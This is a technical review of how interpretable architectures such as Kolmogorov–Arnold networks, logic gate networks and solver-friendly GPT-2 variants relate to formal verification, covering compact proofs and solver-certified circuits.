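A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) has a learned curve on every connection, and its nodes only add the curves' outputs. Each curve has one input and one output, so anyone can plot it. To compute sin(x + y²), an ideal KAN needs a straight line for x, a parabola for y and a sine wave for the sum of those two outputs.

Training may not find those curves. In Bagrow and Bongard (2026), *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, a KAN with one layer too many fitted this function fairly well, but none of its curves resembled the expected ones. When training could remove connections, the first layer's curves resembled x and y², but the sine wave was still spread over two layers. When training could also adjust the depth, the network could avoid splitting the sine wave this way.

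In a model of concrete strength, the combined method reduced the number of curves from 351 to 64, with a slightly lower error, but 64 connected curves are still a lot to follow. Even when the curves are perfect, a reader may need some algebra to interpret them, because a KAN that combines curves only by addition can't multiply two inputs directly. It can compute xy as ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)², using only lines and parabolas, but the reader has to recognise this as a product.

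### Straightening the curves for a solver

Solvers for piecewise-linear networks can't use these curves as they are. In *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions*, Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026) approximate each curve with straight pieces and calculate the largest error. An approximation with five pieces equals a weighted sum of five ReLUs, so the network becomes a ReLU network with a small unknown error at each curve. A mixed-integer solver then finds limits on the output that allow for every possible error. These limits also apply to the original network, unlike a proof about a pruned copy.

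More pieces improve precision but make the problem larger. Replacing the parabola x² between −1 and 1 with four pieces of equal width gives a largest error of 0.0625, and using eight reduces it to 0.0156. But ten curves with four pieces each allow about a million combinations, and ten with eight pieces each allow about a billion. Schwartz and colleagues therefore fix the total number of pieces and give more to the curves whose errors could affect the output most.

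The tests used KANs with 20 to 22,200 parameters and an average of five pieces per curve. For the largest, a weather model, the gap between the upper and lower limits on the output was 0.511 when each input could move by 0.01. The gap was 0.715 with interval bounds, and the same when the pieces were shared equally among the curves. The method usually narrowed the gap, but on a network for a prosthetic device it gave 0.792, compared with 0.752 for interval bounds. On a KAN with 53,200 parameters, it exceeded the 1,000-second time limit for all but the smallest numbers of pieces.

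Much of the remaining width is probably slack. When the inputs were allowed to move ten times as far, the weather model's width grew only from 0.511 to 0.691, and the width for a KAN that solves the heat equation stayed at 1.814. Schwartz and colleagues measured each curve's error at 1,000 points and left out the correction for the gaps between those points. They judged the correction negligible in the cases they checked, but without it the limits are not strictly proven.

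Su and Liu (2026) show in *Tight Asymptotic Bounds on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions* that if no hidden layer is narrower than the input, the maximum number of regions grows as *k* to the power *dT*, where *k* is the number of pieces per curve, *d* the number of inputs and *T* the number of layers. With two inputs and three layers, doubling the pieces per curve multiplies this growth term by 64. As with ReLU networks, the set of inputs under test may contain far fewer regions.

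### Do readable parts make a readable network?

In *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025) write that nobody can inspect or verify what ordinary networks learn, and propose networks of IF-THEN rules as an interpretable alternative. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines a small ordinary network that computes XOR and finds four different logic formulas that fit its neurons equally well. Logic networks remove this source of doubt. In a logic gate network, for example, each gate's operation is known, so a description of the gates is perfectly faithful.

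A network made of small readable functions may still explain very little. Adding two 16-bit numbers takes 140 NAND gates (AND with the answer reversed), by the formula Yue and Jha use to count operations. A reader who sees only the gates and their connections would have to work out that the circuit performs addition.

Depth makes this much harder. A gate in the third layer depends on at most eight input digits, so a program could write out its 256-row truth table and extract a short rule. The largest networks that Kresse and colleagues verified are therefore equivalent to 300 such rules and a vote. After ten layers, a gate can depend on 1,024 digits, and its full table would be too large to write out.

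As with affine formulas, how easy a gate is to interpret depends on the type of data. A gate that combines "over 34" and "married" has an obvious meaning, but one that combines two pixels does not.

None of these experiments tested whether people understood the networks. Benamira and colleagues counted rules, Yue and Jha drew diagrams, and Bagrow and Bongard counted curves and layers. Kresse and colleagues measured only accuracy and verification. In a direct test, people would try to predict a network's outputs for new inputs or find a fault that the researchers had planted. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence for verifiability is much stronger than the evidence for readability. A solver can check a property of 900 gates in seconds, but a person would struggle to read them all.

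### Accuracy and scale

The accuracy gap is small or even reversed on many tabular datasets but exceeds 25 percentage points on Letter. Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, explain that larger logic networks do not reliably close such gaps, partly because the training signal fades as it passes back through the softened layers. They trained logic networks to imitate the class probabilities of a more accurate ordinary network. This improved accuracy by up to 15% without making the final model much larger, though the benefit varied by dataset.

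Image classifiers need far more gates. The CIFAR-10 networks in *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) have 12,000 or 128,000 gates per layer, at least 40 times as many as the widest networks that Kresse and colleagues verified. Earlier designs generally stopped improving or got worse as they grew, while a new one kept gaining accuracy with depth. But greater depth makes short rules harder to extract.

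Simply widening the networks has not worked well either. In *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers built from small trees of gates. As they increased the width setting from 128 to 512, the average number of truth-table entries on which two trees differed fell from 3.05 to 1.86, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 levelled off. They improved accuracy by adding a circuit that chooses which group of trees to use for each image. The network still consists of gates that a SAT solver could encode, but a reader must now also work out why the circuit chooses one group over another.

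## Transformers rebuilt for a solver

Networks of logic gates and truth tables are still far from language models. A less drastic option keeps the transformer and replaces only the parts that a solver handles badly. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) did this for a model the size of GPT-2 and then looked for circuits inside it. This is the most direct test so far of whether easier verification brings easier interpretation. The new parts reduced accuracy only slightly and made circuits easier to encode, but they didn't concentrate each behaviour in a small part of the model.

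### Which parts get in the way

Normalisation is an obstacle to both verification and interpretability. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the residual-stream vector and divides by its standard deviation, σ. Engineers can fold the subtraction into neighbouring weights, but σ has to be recomputed for every token. A solver must therefore bound a fraction whose denominator is the square root of a sum of squares.

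Normalisation makes a transformer harder to interpret because σ depends on everything in the vector. A component that adds 1 to a coordinate contributes 0.5 after normalisation if σ is 2, but 0.25 if other components have raised σ to 4. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, explains that this dependence prevents researchers from splitting a transformer cleanly into separate paths. Researchers usually treat σ as a constant and accept the error.

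Attention brings two more obstacles. One is the softmax that turns a head's scores for the earlier tokens into weights. The other is that the head multiplies pairs of quantities that can both change with the input. It multiplies queries by keys to get the scores, and the weights by the tokens' values to get its output.

The products are less of a problem for interpretation. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) write the query and the key as sums of features, so the score becomes a sum over pairs of features. They applied this to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". Earlier methods, which held the attention weights fixed, showed that the model copied "Sally" but not why it attended to that word. The feature pairs showed that the relevant heads attended to names,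 particularly those of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys, the model suggested generic names instead.

This explanation is incomplete because softmax makes a token's weight depend on the scores of other tokens as well as its own. Kamath and colleagues can list the feature pairs for every token, but they still have to find the important negative ones by hand.

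### Taking normalisation out of GPT-2

Heimersheim first removed LayerNorm from the smallest GPT-2 model by replacing σ with a constant. Doing this everywhere at once broke the model beyond repair, so he removed the normalisation steps one at a time and trained the model briefly after each removal.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. They first removed the normalisation before each MLP, working upwards through the layers. They then removed it from the inputs to the queries and keys, then from the inputs to the values, and removed the final normalisation last. Each time, they replaced σ with a constant equal to its average at the moment of removal. A penalty during training kept σ similar from token to token, so that a constant would be a good substitute.

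The table shows how much the loss rose. On OpenWebText, the text used for the extra training, the rise is relative to a model that had the same extra training but kept its normalisation. On the Pile, a broader collection, the rise is relative to the original model. The researchers removed Pile sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

| Model | Extra training steps | Rise in loss, OpenWebText | Rise in loss, filtered Pile |
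|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 300 | 0.067 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 500 | 0.025 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 Large | 600 | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

For GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, the increase is about 0.03 on both, and longer training didn't close the gap. Heimersheim estimated that an increase of 0.05 is roughly equivalent to shrinking the smallest model from 117 to 93 million parameters.

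These averages hide a serious failure on the unfiltered Pile, where removing normalisation raised GPT-2 XL's average loss from 2.44 to 130 but hardly changed its median. A very small number of sequences caused the whole increase, apparently because the model was far too confident in its predictions on them. Normalisation limits the size of the vectors each layer receives, and without it an unusual input can push them far outside their normal range. The model might be easier for a solver to analyse without normalisation, but the solver might also find more counterexamples.

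#### What became exact and what did not

Direct logit attribution estimates how much one component adds directly to a token's score, treating σ as fixed. Baroni and colleagues compared these estimates with the true change in the score when they subtracted the component's output from the final vector. For the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, the average error was 49% of the average true effect. Without normalisation, the error was zero because the score is then a plain sum of contributions.

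Attribution patching uses a network's gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation in one prompt with the matching activation from another. Its errors were about as large without LayerNorm, which many researchers had blamed for them. The softmax, the multiplications in attention and the nonlinear activation function all remain, and any of them could be responsible.

Removing normalisation also changed the model that researchers wanted to explain. GPT-2 Medium has a few neurons that adjust its confidence through the final normalisation. In the edited model, replacing the activations of the top three such neurons with their averages no longer affected the loss. The edited models were also more confident than the originals and less well calibrated. An explanation of an edited model may therefore miss something that the original does, and Heimersheim doesn't know how far such findings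 transfer to the original.

*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) describes a gentler method that gradually replaces each normalisation step with a fixed linear map. Removing the final normalisation step was still fragile, so the difficulty doesn't seem specific to one procedure.

### Attention weights that can be zero

Sparsemax is a replacement for softmax made of straight pieces. It subtracts a threshold τ from every score and sets negative results to zero:

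weightᵢ = max(scoreᵢ − τ, 0)

The threshold τ is the number that makes the weights add up to 1. For scores of 1, 0.4 and −0.5, τ is 0.2 and the weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Softmax would give 0.56, 0.31 and 0.13.

As long as the same tokens have positive weights, each weight is an affine function of the scores. In the example, the first weight is (1 + score₁ − score₂)/2. A solver can therefore split the problem into cases by which tokens have positive weights, much as it splits a ReLU into on and off. With ten tokens, there are up to 1,023 cases for each query.

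Sparsemax does not remove the products from attention. Each score is quadratic in the attention layer's input vectors, and multiplying the weight by a value makes the head's output cubic, even within a single case.

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, tested how well an exact solver could handle these remaining products. They trained small transformers to predict when a car will leave its lane, from ten time steps of 14 measurements each, and removed the division from LayerNorm. With one layer, the sparsemax model predicted the direction correctly 98.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for softmax, so replacing softmax with sparsemax did not reduce accuracy on this task.

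Even so, a network of about 1,600 neurons was difficult for the solver. When only the last time step could vary, the problem contained about 700 quadratic constraints and 2,500 yes-or-no variables. On five examples, the solver took an average of 2,367 seconds with a plain encoding and 223 seconds after Liao and colleagues tightened the bounds and searched outwards from the original input in stages. Each run covered a single input, so the method is far from handling a language model.

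#### Do zero weights help a reader?

Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, found that making attention heads focus on fewer tokens did not make models easier to interpret on three text classification tasks. The vector at each position may already contain information from many other words before an attention layer acts, so attending to few positions doesn't mean that only a few words are influential. On film reviews, they scored how widely influence on these vectors was spread, from 0 (one word) to 1 (all words equally). The vectors scored 0.76 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax, which makes attention sparser. As attention became sparser, its weights agreed less with other estimates of which words mattered.

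Those experiments tested whether attention works as a saliency map. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) studied a more mechanistic question and got more encouraging results. They gave every query-key pair a gate that is either open or closed, then trained existing models to open as few gates as possible while keeping the loss below a target. The penalty on open gates grows while the loss is below the target and shrinks when it is above.

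GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention edges (links from one token to another), and its loss rose by about 0.02. OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, and its loss rose by about 0.04. Draye and colleagues looked for the smallest set of components that explained 90% of the model's preference for the right answer on simple tasks. The sparse models needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer edges between components. The reduction in heads is more persuasive, because removing attention edges necessarily leaves fewer connections to count.

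Barez and colleagues say the main limitation of this approach is that it requires fine-tuning an already trained language model. The models would still be difficult for a solver because the gates multiply the usual softmax weights instead of replacing them, and a product of query and key controls each gate. Draye and colleagues didn't try to verify anything, but their method appears to make models easier to interpret without removing any of the operations that are hard for a solver.

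### A GPT-2-sized model built for a solver

Somani replaced softmax with sparsemax and GPT-2's GeLU with LeakyReLU. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant, so its graph has two straight pieces, like ReLU's.

Normalisation was harder to replace. Three simple substitutes diverged during training, and another was stable but inaccurate. The best, Signed L1 BandNorm, separates the positive and negative entries of the vector and keeps the total of each within a set band. It avoids dividing by σ, but a model using it predicted text noticeably worse than one using LayerNorm. Somani therefore also trained a model with ordinary normalisation and removed the normalisation afterwards, as Baroni and colleagues had done.

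The table shows the effect on OpenWebText loss compared with an ordinary GPT-2 model trained the same way, which had a loss of 3.134.

| Changes to the model | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| Sparsemax | 0.0633 |
| Sparsemax and LeakyReLU | 0.0629 |
| Sparsemax and LeakyReLU, with normalisation removed afterwards | 0.0716 |
| BandNorm | 0.1840 |
| BandNorm, sparsemax and LeakyReLU | 0.1960 |

LeakyReLU had no measurable penalty, and removing normalisation added only 0.0087. A rise of 0.07 matters in a commercial model, but it is tiny compared with the penalty from weight-sparse training. Being able to train such a model doesn't mean the whole model can be verified. Somani found that the solver still couldn't handle a direct encoding of even a circuit from a model of this size, largely because of the products in attention.

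### Proofs about very small circuits

Somani first tested the proofs on a model with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. It had two tasks: choosing the quotation mark that closes a string, and choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket. Each task had only 128 possible inputs. Somani extracted a circuit for each, setting everything outside it to zero, and used a solver to prove four properties:

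- **Equivalence:** the circuit makes the same choice as a short reference program on every input.
- **Invariance:** changing irrelevant tokens never changes the choice.
- **Edge necessity:** for every connection in the circuit, there is at least one input on which deleting it changes the choice.
- **Robustness:** no change below a stated size to the final residual-stream vector changes the choice.

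The solver proved all four properties for both tasks. Somani concedes that checking equivalence doesn't need a solver, since a computer can run all 128 inputs. The same is true of invariance and edge necessity. Robustness covers infinitely many changes, so it requires a proof.

Removing normalisation makes that proof very simple. Let **w** be the difference between the output weights of the chosen token and those of its rival. If the margin between their scores is *m* and each coordinate of the final vector can move by at most ε, the margin can fall by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values in **w**. The choice is therefore safe up to exactly

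ε = *m* / Σ|wᵢ|

With a margin of 2 and weights whose absolute values add up to 50, each coordinate can move by up to 0.04. This is the same kind of calculation as the Lipschitz certificate for an entire network, but it covers only the last step, so it doesn't guarantee anything about changes to the text.

BandNorm was a replacement meant to help the solver, but it also complicates the calculation because a small change can push a total past the edge of its band, where a different formula applies. In one retrained model, half the inputs for each task were this close to an edge. Somani found no change that altered the answer, but the verifier could handle only one formula at a time and returned "unknown". For a matching model without normalisation, the verifier produced a proof directly.

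#### Heads that follow a written rule

Somani introduced program heads to get rid of the query-key products. A program head keeps the matrices that produce an ordinary head's values and output, but it attends according to a written rule. The rule can use "and", "or" and "not" to combine conditions on the tokens' identities, their positions and fixed distances between them. For example, it could select every earlier quotation mark. Once the prompt is known, the attention weights are constants, so the head is a linear function of its inputs.

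The solver's encoding was smaller after each change. For a small quotation-mark circuit with BandNorm, it needed about 113,000 assertions (individual constraints) per connection. Without normalisation, the same circuit needed 66,000. With program heads as well, the figure was 31,000, though this comparison is less exact because Somani had to extract a new circuit. These counts measure the size of the problem, and solve time need not fall in proportion.

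A program head is also easy to read, because its rule already explains where it attends. But installing one doesn't ensure that the model uses it. When Somani continued training on the task alone, the model could learn not to use the program. Penalising reliance on other heads one at a time could move the behaviour to yet another head. The small circuits passed only after Somani constrained how the model behaved with heads removed, both separately and together. Somani sometimes had to repeat the process when a new route appeared.

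### Checking programs taken from sparse circuits

A solver can also test a written explanation of a circuit without changing the model. Somani tried this on two behaviours derived from the weight-sparse circuits that Gao and colleagues released. Somani trained a small ReLU network to imitate each circuit's choices on short token sequences, then searched for a matching program among simple ones built from counters, switches and thresholds. The solver looked for any input on which the program and the ReLU network disagreed.

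For quotation marks, the best program agreed with the circuit on every task example, but the solver found a three-token input on which they differed: an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark. The program closed the string with a double quotation mark, while the circuit and its imitation used a single one. No other program in the same family matched the circuit everywhere, though a more complicated program might.

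Most people would agree with the program here, so the counterexample seems to expose a mistake in the circuit as much as one in the explanation. This is useful to someone interpreting the circuit, because the explanation had seemed to describe what the circuit does when it actually described what the circuit should do, and the ordinary examples didn't reveal the difference.

On the bracket-counting task, the solver proved that the program and the ReLU network agree on every sequence in the set. The network also matched the circuit on all of them, so the program reproduces the circuit's choices exactly on that set. These results don't cover longer sequences or show whether the circuit behaves like the full model it came from.

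### A proof at the scale of GPT-2

At full scale, Somani originally aimed to find circuits in the rebuilt model and test them on prompts set aside in advance. Each set of test prompts could be used only once, so that the choice of circuit could not gradually be fitted to the answers. Several attempts failed on a single bracket prompt. In the last attempt, the quotation-mark circuit got one prompt wrong. The bracket circuit was exact, but only when it included all 144 attention heads in the model, so it did not narrow the behaviour down to particular heads. The two tasks are nearly the same, since both require the model to find an opening symbol and choose the matching closing symbol.

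Somani then constructed a circuit instead of searching for one, replacing the selected attention heads with program heads. Further training changed only their value and output matrices. Without the program heads, the model is therefore identical before and after this training, which proves that the training didn't create a new way around them.

The resulting quotation-mark circuit has three connections and satisfied all four properties on 1,280 prompts. The check took 66.61 seconds. For each prompt, the program computed the attention weights from the written rule, found which side of zero each LeakyReLU's input was on, and calculated the scores as exact fractions. Comparing the answers then took no measurable time because there were no cases left to search.

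This is progress on encoding, since solvers couldn't handle the same kind of circuit with ordinary query-key attention. But the short time doesn't show that solvers can now handle circuits of this size in general. Apart from the robustness property, the proof only checks a list of prompts one at a time. The list includes the prompts Somani used to develop and test the earlier circuits, so these checks provide no evidence about unseen prompts.

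Somani's three connections also can't be compared with the nine in Gao and colleagues' quotation-mark circuit, because Somani's join much larger parts, such as the output of an attention layer and the final scores.

### Why the behaviour stayed spread out

The training constraint prevented the model from forming new routes around the program heads, but the model already had one. When Somani removed the selected heads, the model still produced the behaviour through this backup route on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. The full model therefore depended on those heads for at most 24 prompts, about 2%.

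This doesn't contradict the proof of edge necessity, which concerns the circuit with the rest of the model deleted, where each connection is needed on at least one prompt. In the full model, other heads can do the same job. An auditor who read only the proof might conclude that disabling the circuit would disable the behaviour, which is nearly always false.

Ordinary language models have backups too. Kamath and colleagues had to alter 3–10% of the heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku to change its behaviour, and suspect that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. Sparsemax, LeakyReLU and the removal of normalisation don't discourage this redundancy. Even with sparsemax, which can stop a head from attending to irrelevant tokens, several heads can still attend to the same relevant one. Each change makes the parts simpler to describe but doesn't limit how many the model uses.

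The standard of proof probably also makes the circuits look larger. Somani required the right choice on every prompt, and several of the rejected bracket circuits failed on only one prompt. Gao and colleagues' circuits only had to keep the average error low. A much smaller bracket circuit might have met that standard, and an interpreter might have found it adequate. The 144-head result shows that the exact behaviour depends on many heads, but leaves open whether a few of them produce most of it.

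The methods that did shrink circuits directly penalised connections between tokens, as in Draye and colleagues' models, or between neurons, as in weight-sparse training. Somani suggests combining sparse weights with solver-friendly parts. To test whether the solver-friendly parts help localisation, researchers would need to train models with each change alone and with both, match their losses, and compare the number of heads needed at the same standard of accuracy. They should also remove each circuit from its full model, since that test revealed the backup route that the solver's proof did not cover.

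## Using proofs and explanations on each other

Researchers can also use results from interpretability in verification, and vice versa, without changing the network. Knowing how a network computes its answers can shorten a proof about it, and a solver can check an explanation on inputs that nobody has tested. Both approaches have worked on small networks, but on larger ones it is hard to bound the parts of the computation that the explanation leaves out.

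### From an explanation to a shorter proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model had one attention head and no MLP. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough for a computer to run them all and prove each model's exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%. But this brute-force method requires no understanding of the model, and each extra number in the input multiplies the work by at least 64.

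To find shorter proofs, the researchers first worked out what the trained models do. The head attends more to larger numbers, and the order of the numbers hardly matters. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4. The head then copies what it attends to into the output. If an input contains 50 and three numbers no larger than 40, nearly all the attention goes to 50. If the other three are all 49, 50 gets only about 53%, which leaves less room for error.

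The researchers write a program that calculates a lower bound on accuracy from the model's weights, rather than using a general-purpose solver. They prove that the program never overstates the accuracy of any model with this architecture. The explanation only determines which shortcuts the program takes, so a wrong explanation leads to a low bound, but the bound is still valid.

One shortcut works because attention computes a weighted average. For the input (10, 3, 25, 7), the program keeps the largest number, 25, and the last number, 7, because the model gives its answer at the last position. It then checks simpler inputs in which the other places hold copies of a single number, such as (10, 10, 25, 7) and (3, 3, 25, 7). If the model is right on all the simpler inputs, it is also right on the original, because mixing 10 and 3 can't do more harm than the worse of the two alone. So the program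 only has to check combinations of three numbers, however long the input is. This is called the cubic proof because the work grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

A sub-cubic proof considers only pairs of numbers. It treats all numbers well below the maximum alike and assumes the most damaging one is present. This works because attention rises steadily with a number's size.

| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Average proved accuracy |
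|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, cruder bounds on sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. Most of that reduction comes from the architecture, since the proof uses little of what the researchers learned about the trained weights. The sub-cubic proof needs the whole explanation, but it takes only about 16 times fewer operations than the cubic one and loses another 25 points. The reduction isn't worth that loss for a vocabulary of 64, but it might be for a vocabulary of 50,000, where the cube is 50,000 times the square, if the bound did not weaken at that size.

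Gross and colleagues also found that more accurate explanations gave tighter bounds. Some of their proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of each number, which is approximately true of every model, to varying degrees. Among proofs of similar length, the bounds were generally tighter for the models that fitted this assumption better.

### Why small errors compound

The last two rows of the table differ only in how the program bounds a sum. If two parts of a model depend on the same number, finding the worst case for each part separately can miss a cancellation between them, as interval bounds do with x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The proved accuracy rose from 34.9% to 70.2% when the program moved the average effect of one part into the other before looking for the worst cases.

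This trick works only when the researchers know how the parts cancel. The rest of the model looks like noise, and its errors have no known pattern. If 100 errors of equal size have random signs, their sum is typically about 10 times the size of one error. Without knowing the signs, a proof has to allow for a sum 100 times the size of one error, which is about 10 times the typical sum. If this happens at three steps in a row, the bound can become 1,000 times too large.

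Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they simplified each of the matrices that determine attention. The combined simplification was very accurate, but bounding each matrix's error separately gave a total orders of magnitude too large, which made the proof useless. In another example, they simplified the direct path from the last number to the output, which has almost no effect on the answer. The proved accuracy was 63.3% with a careful bound on the error from this simplification, but about 0.0003%, or roughly 57 of the 16.8 million inputs, with a crude one.

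The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. They suggest estimating the typical error instead of the worst one, but that estimate would not be a proof.

ReLU layers have the same difficulty. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied small transformers that add two numbers, *a* and *b*, and output the remainder after dividing by 59. Earlier researchers had described the inputs and outputs of the layer of 512 ReLU neurons, but not how it gets from one to the other. Yip and colleagues found that it approximates an integral. Each neuron responds to *a* + *b* as a wave with its own phase φ, and affects the score of each possible answer *c* as a wave with phase 2φ. For waves of frequency *k*, the sum over the neurons is close to

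∫ ReLU[cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] · cos(*kc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

where φ goes once around the circle. The right-hand side is largest when *c* is the correct answer. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve.

To check this explanation, the researchers bounded the difference between the rectangles and the true area. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of neurons and doesn't require running the model on the 3,481 pairs of inputs. For the model's four main frequencies, the proved bound on the error was 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, while the true error was 3% to 5%. A bound below 100% is still informative, but these were 10 to 16 times the true error. The bounds are loose because the calculation assumes that the curve is at its steepest everywhere and that every rectangle errs in the same direction. The researchers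 know that some of the errors cancel but have no quick way to calculate how much.

### A test between rival explanations

Even a loose bound can help researchers choose between explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible pairs of inputs. One earlier team had proposed that such a network represents each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Another had proposed that each neuron sorts the rearrangements into families and treats all members of a family alike.

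Wu and colleagues found a structure that explains both observations. A neuron's weights come from a small set of vectors, and the rearrangements only swap these vectors. If a network followed this pattern exactly, checking one input would be enough to verify all 14,400, because the symmetry makes them equivalent. The proof program builds an idealised network that follows the pattern, checks it with one run, and bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. An input counts as proved correct if the ideal network's margin is larger than that bound.

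They trained 100 networks. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks and proved nothing for roughly half. A program based on the family explanation proved nothing for any of them.

The researchers inspected the networks with poor bounds and found that many lacked part of the expected structure, such as neurons for some pairs of vectors. Every network had the properties described in the earlier papers, so checking for those alone would not have exposed the difference. Experiments that altered parts of the network were less informative, because even on a network that could not fit the family explanation, the results pointed in the same direction as those the explanation's supporters had reported.

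In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use this dispute to argue that interpretability needs agreed standards for choosing between explanations. They consider compact proofs promising because they take into account many qualities of a good explanation. Jaburi also worked on the rearrangement study.

A good bound is strong evidence for an explanation. A poor bound counts against it much less, because whoever turned the informal explanation into a program may have made the program needlessly pessimistic. Wu and colleagues concede that they may have done this with the family explanation, which they regard as incomplete rather than worthless.

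### Proofs from learned features

Writing a new proof by hand for every network and task would not scale. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a general recipe that starts from a crosscoder. A crosscoder is related to a sparse autoencoder, but it uses one set of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers. The recipe bounds the error layer by layer. Each layer can multiply the error it receives by up to its Lipschitz constant, and then adds some more. If every layer has a constant of 2 and adds 0.1, the bound reaches 6.3 after six layers.

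The recipe gives useful bounds for single MLP layers in current language models, but not for a whole model. Networks designed for bounded sensitivity might do better. With a constant of 1 in every layer, the errors in the example would add up to 0.6 without being amplified by later layers. This is an inference, because no proof of this kind seems to have used such a network.

Although the proof failed, the researchers could use part of the added error to measure how strongly features interact, because that part arises when several features affect the same neuron. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature at each neuron supplied on average 30% of the total input from features. Penalizing interactions while training the crosscoder raised this to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality.

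With a moderate penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron of one middle layer preserved 63% of the performance recovered by the full reconstruction, compared with 10% without a penalty. An interpreter would then have fewer combinations to consider. The bound on the interaction error also becomes smaller, so this change to the explanation helps with both aims.

### Circuits that come with a guarantee

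A solver can also help find an explanation. Hadad and colleagues use one to search for circuits that match the full network over a continuous set of inputs. They join the network and a candidate circuit into one larger network that takes a single input and outputs both sets of scores. The solver tries to prove that the two scores for the correct class never differ by more than a stated tolerance. In principle, any verifier that can handle the original type of network can check this.

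The search starts with the whole network as the circuit and works backwards from the output, setting one neuron or image filter at a time to zero. If the solver proves that the circuit still agrees with the network, that neuron or filter stays out. Otherwise it goes back in. The usual method is the same except that it checks agreement only on sample images.

The table compares the two methods on four small networks. Each circuit had to match the network on three images, and circuits found by proof also had to match it on every image within a small distance of those three. GTSRB is a set of traffic sign images, and TaxiNet estimates an aircraft's position on a runway. The "certified" column shows how many of the circuits found by sampling met the stricter standard, which all the circuits found by proof meet.

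| Network | Parts in total | Parts kept, sampling | Certified, sampling | Parts kept, proof | Time, proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

Sampling took less than half a second in every case. Finding circuits with the guarantee takes much longer but, at these distances, adds only a few parts. Most of the circuits found by sampling failed on images very close to the ones used to find them, which is a strong reason to doubt circuits tested only on examples.

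How serious this is depends on how agreement is defined. Two scores can differ by more than the tolerance without changing the answer. In another test on MNIST, the circuit only had to keep the same winning class, with at least half the original lead over the runner-up. Of the circuits found by sampling, 73% passed, and they had five neurons on average, compared with twelve for the proved circuits.

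The size of the input set matters even more. When Hadad and colleagues allowed each MNIST pixel to change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, none of the circuits found by sampling passed, and the proved circuits kept an average of 28.8 of the 31 neurons. When they doubled the distance for TaxiNet, the circuits kept 7.9 of the 8 filters. A guarantee over a larger set can therefore require a circuit that is almost the whole network and no simpler to interpret.

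#### Values outside the circuit

Setting every deleted part to zero is somewhat arbitrary, because those parts may never all be zero in the real network. Hadad and colleagues therefore also looked for circuits that give the right scores for any values of the deleted parts that some input in the set could produce. On CIFAR-10, these circuits kept 65.6 of the 72 filters. Circuits of similar size found with zeros passed this test 46% of the time, and those found with average values passed 33% of the time. On MNIST, the proved circuits were smaller than the others, at 17 neurons compared with 19 or 20, so a stricter test doesn't always lead a one-at-a-time search to a larger circuit.

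#### What "minimal" means

Deleting parts one at a time can miss a much simpler circuit. Consider a network that computes

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x

for inputs from 0 to 1. Removing any one of the three terms changes the output, so the search stops with all three. Yet the two ReLUs cancel, and removing both leaves the output unchanged.

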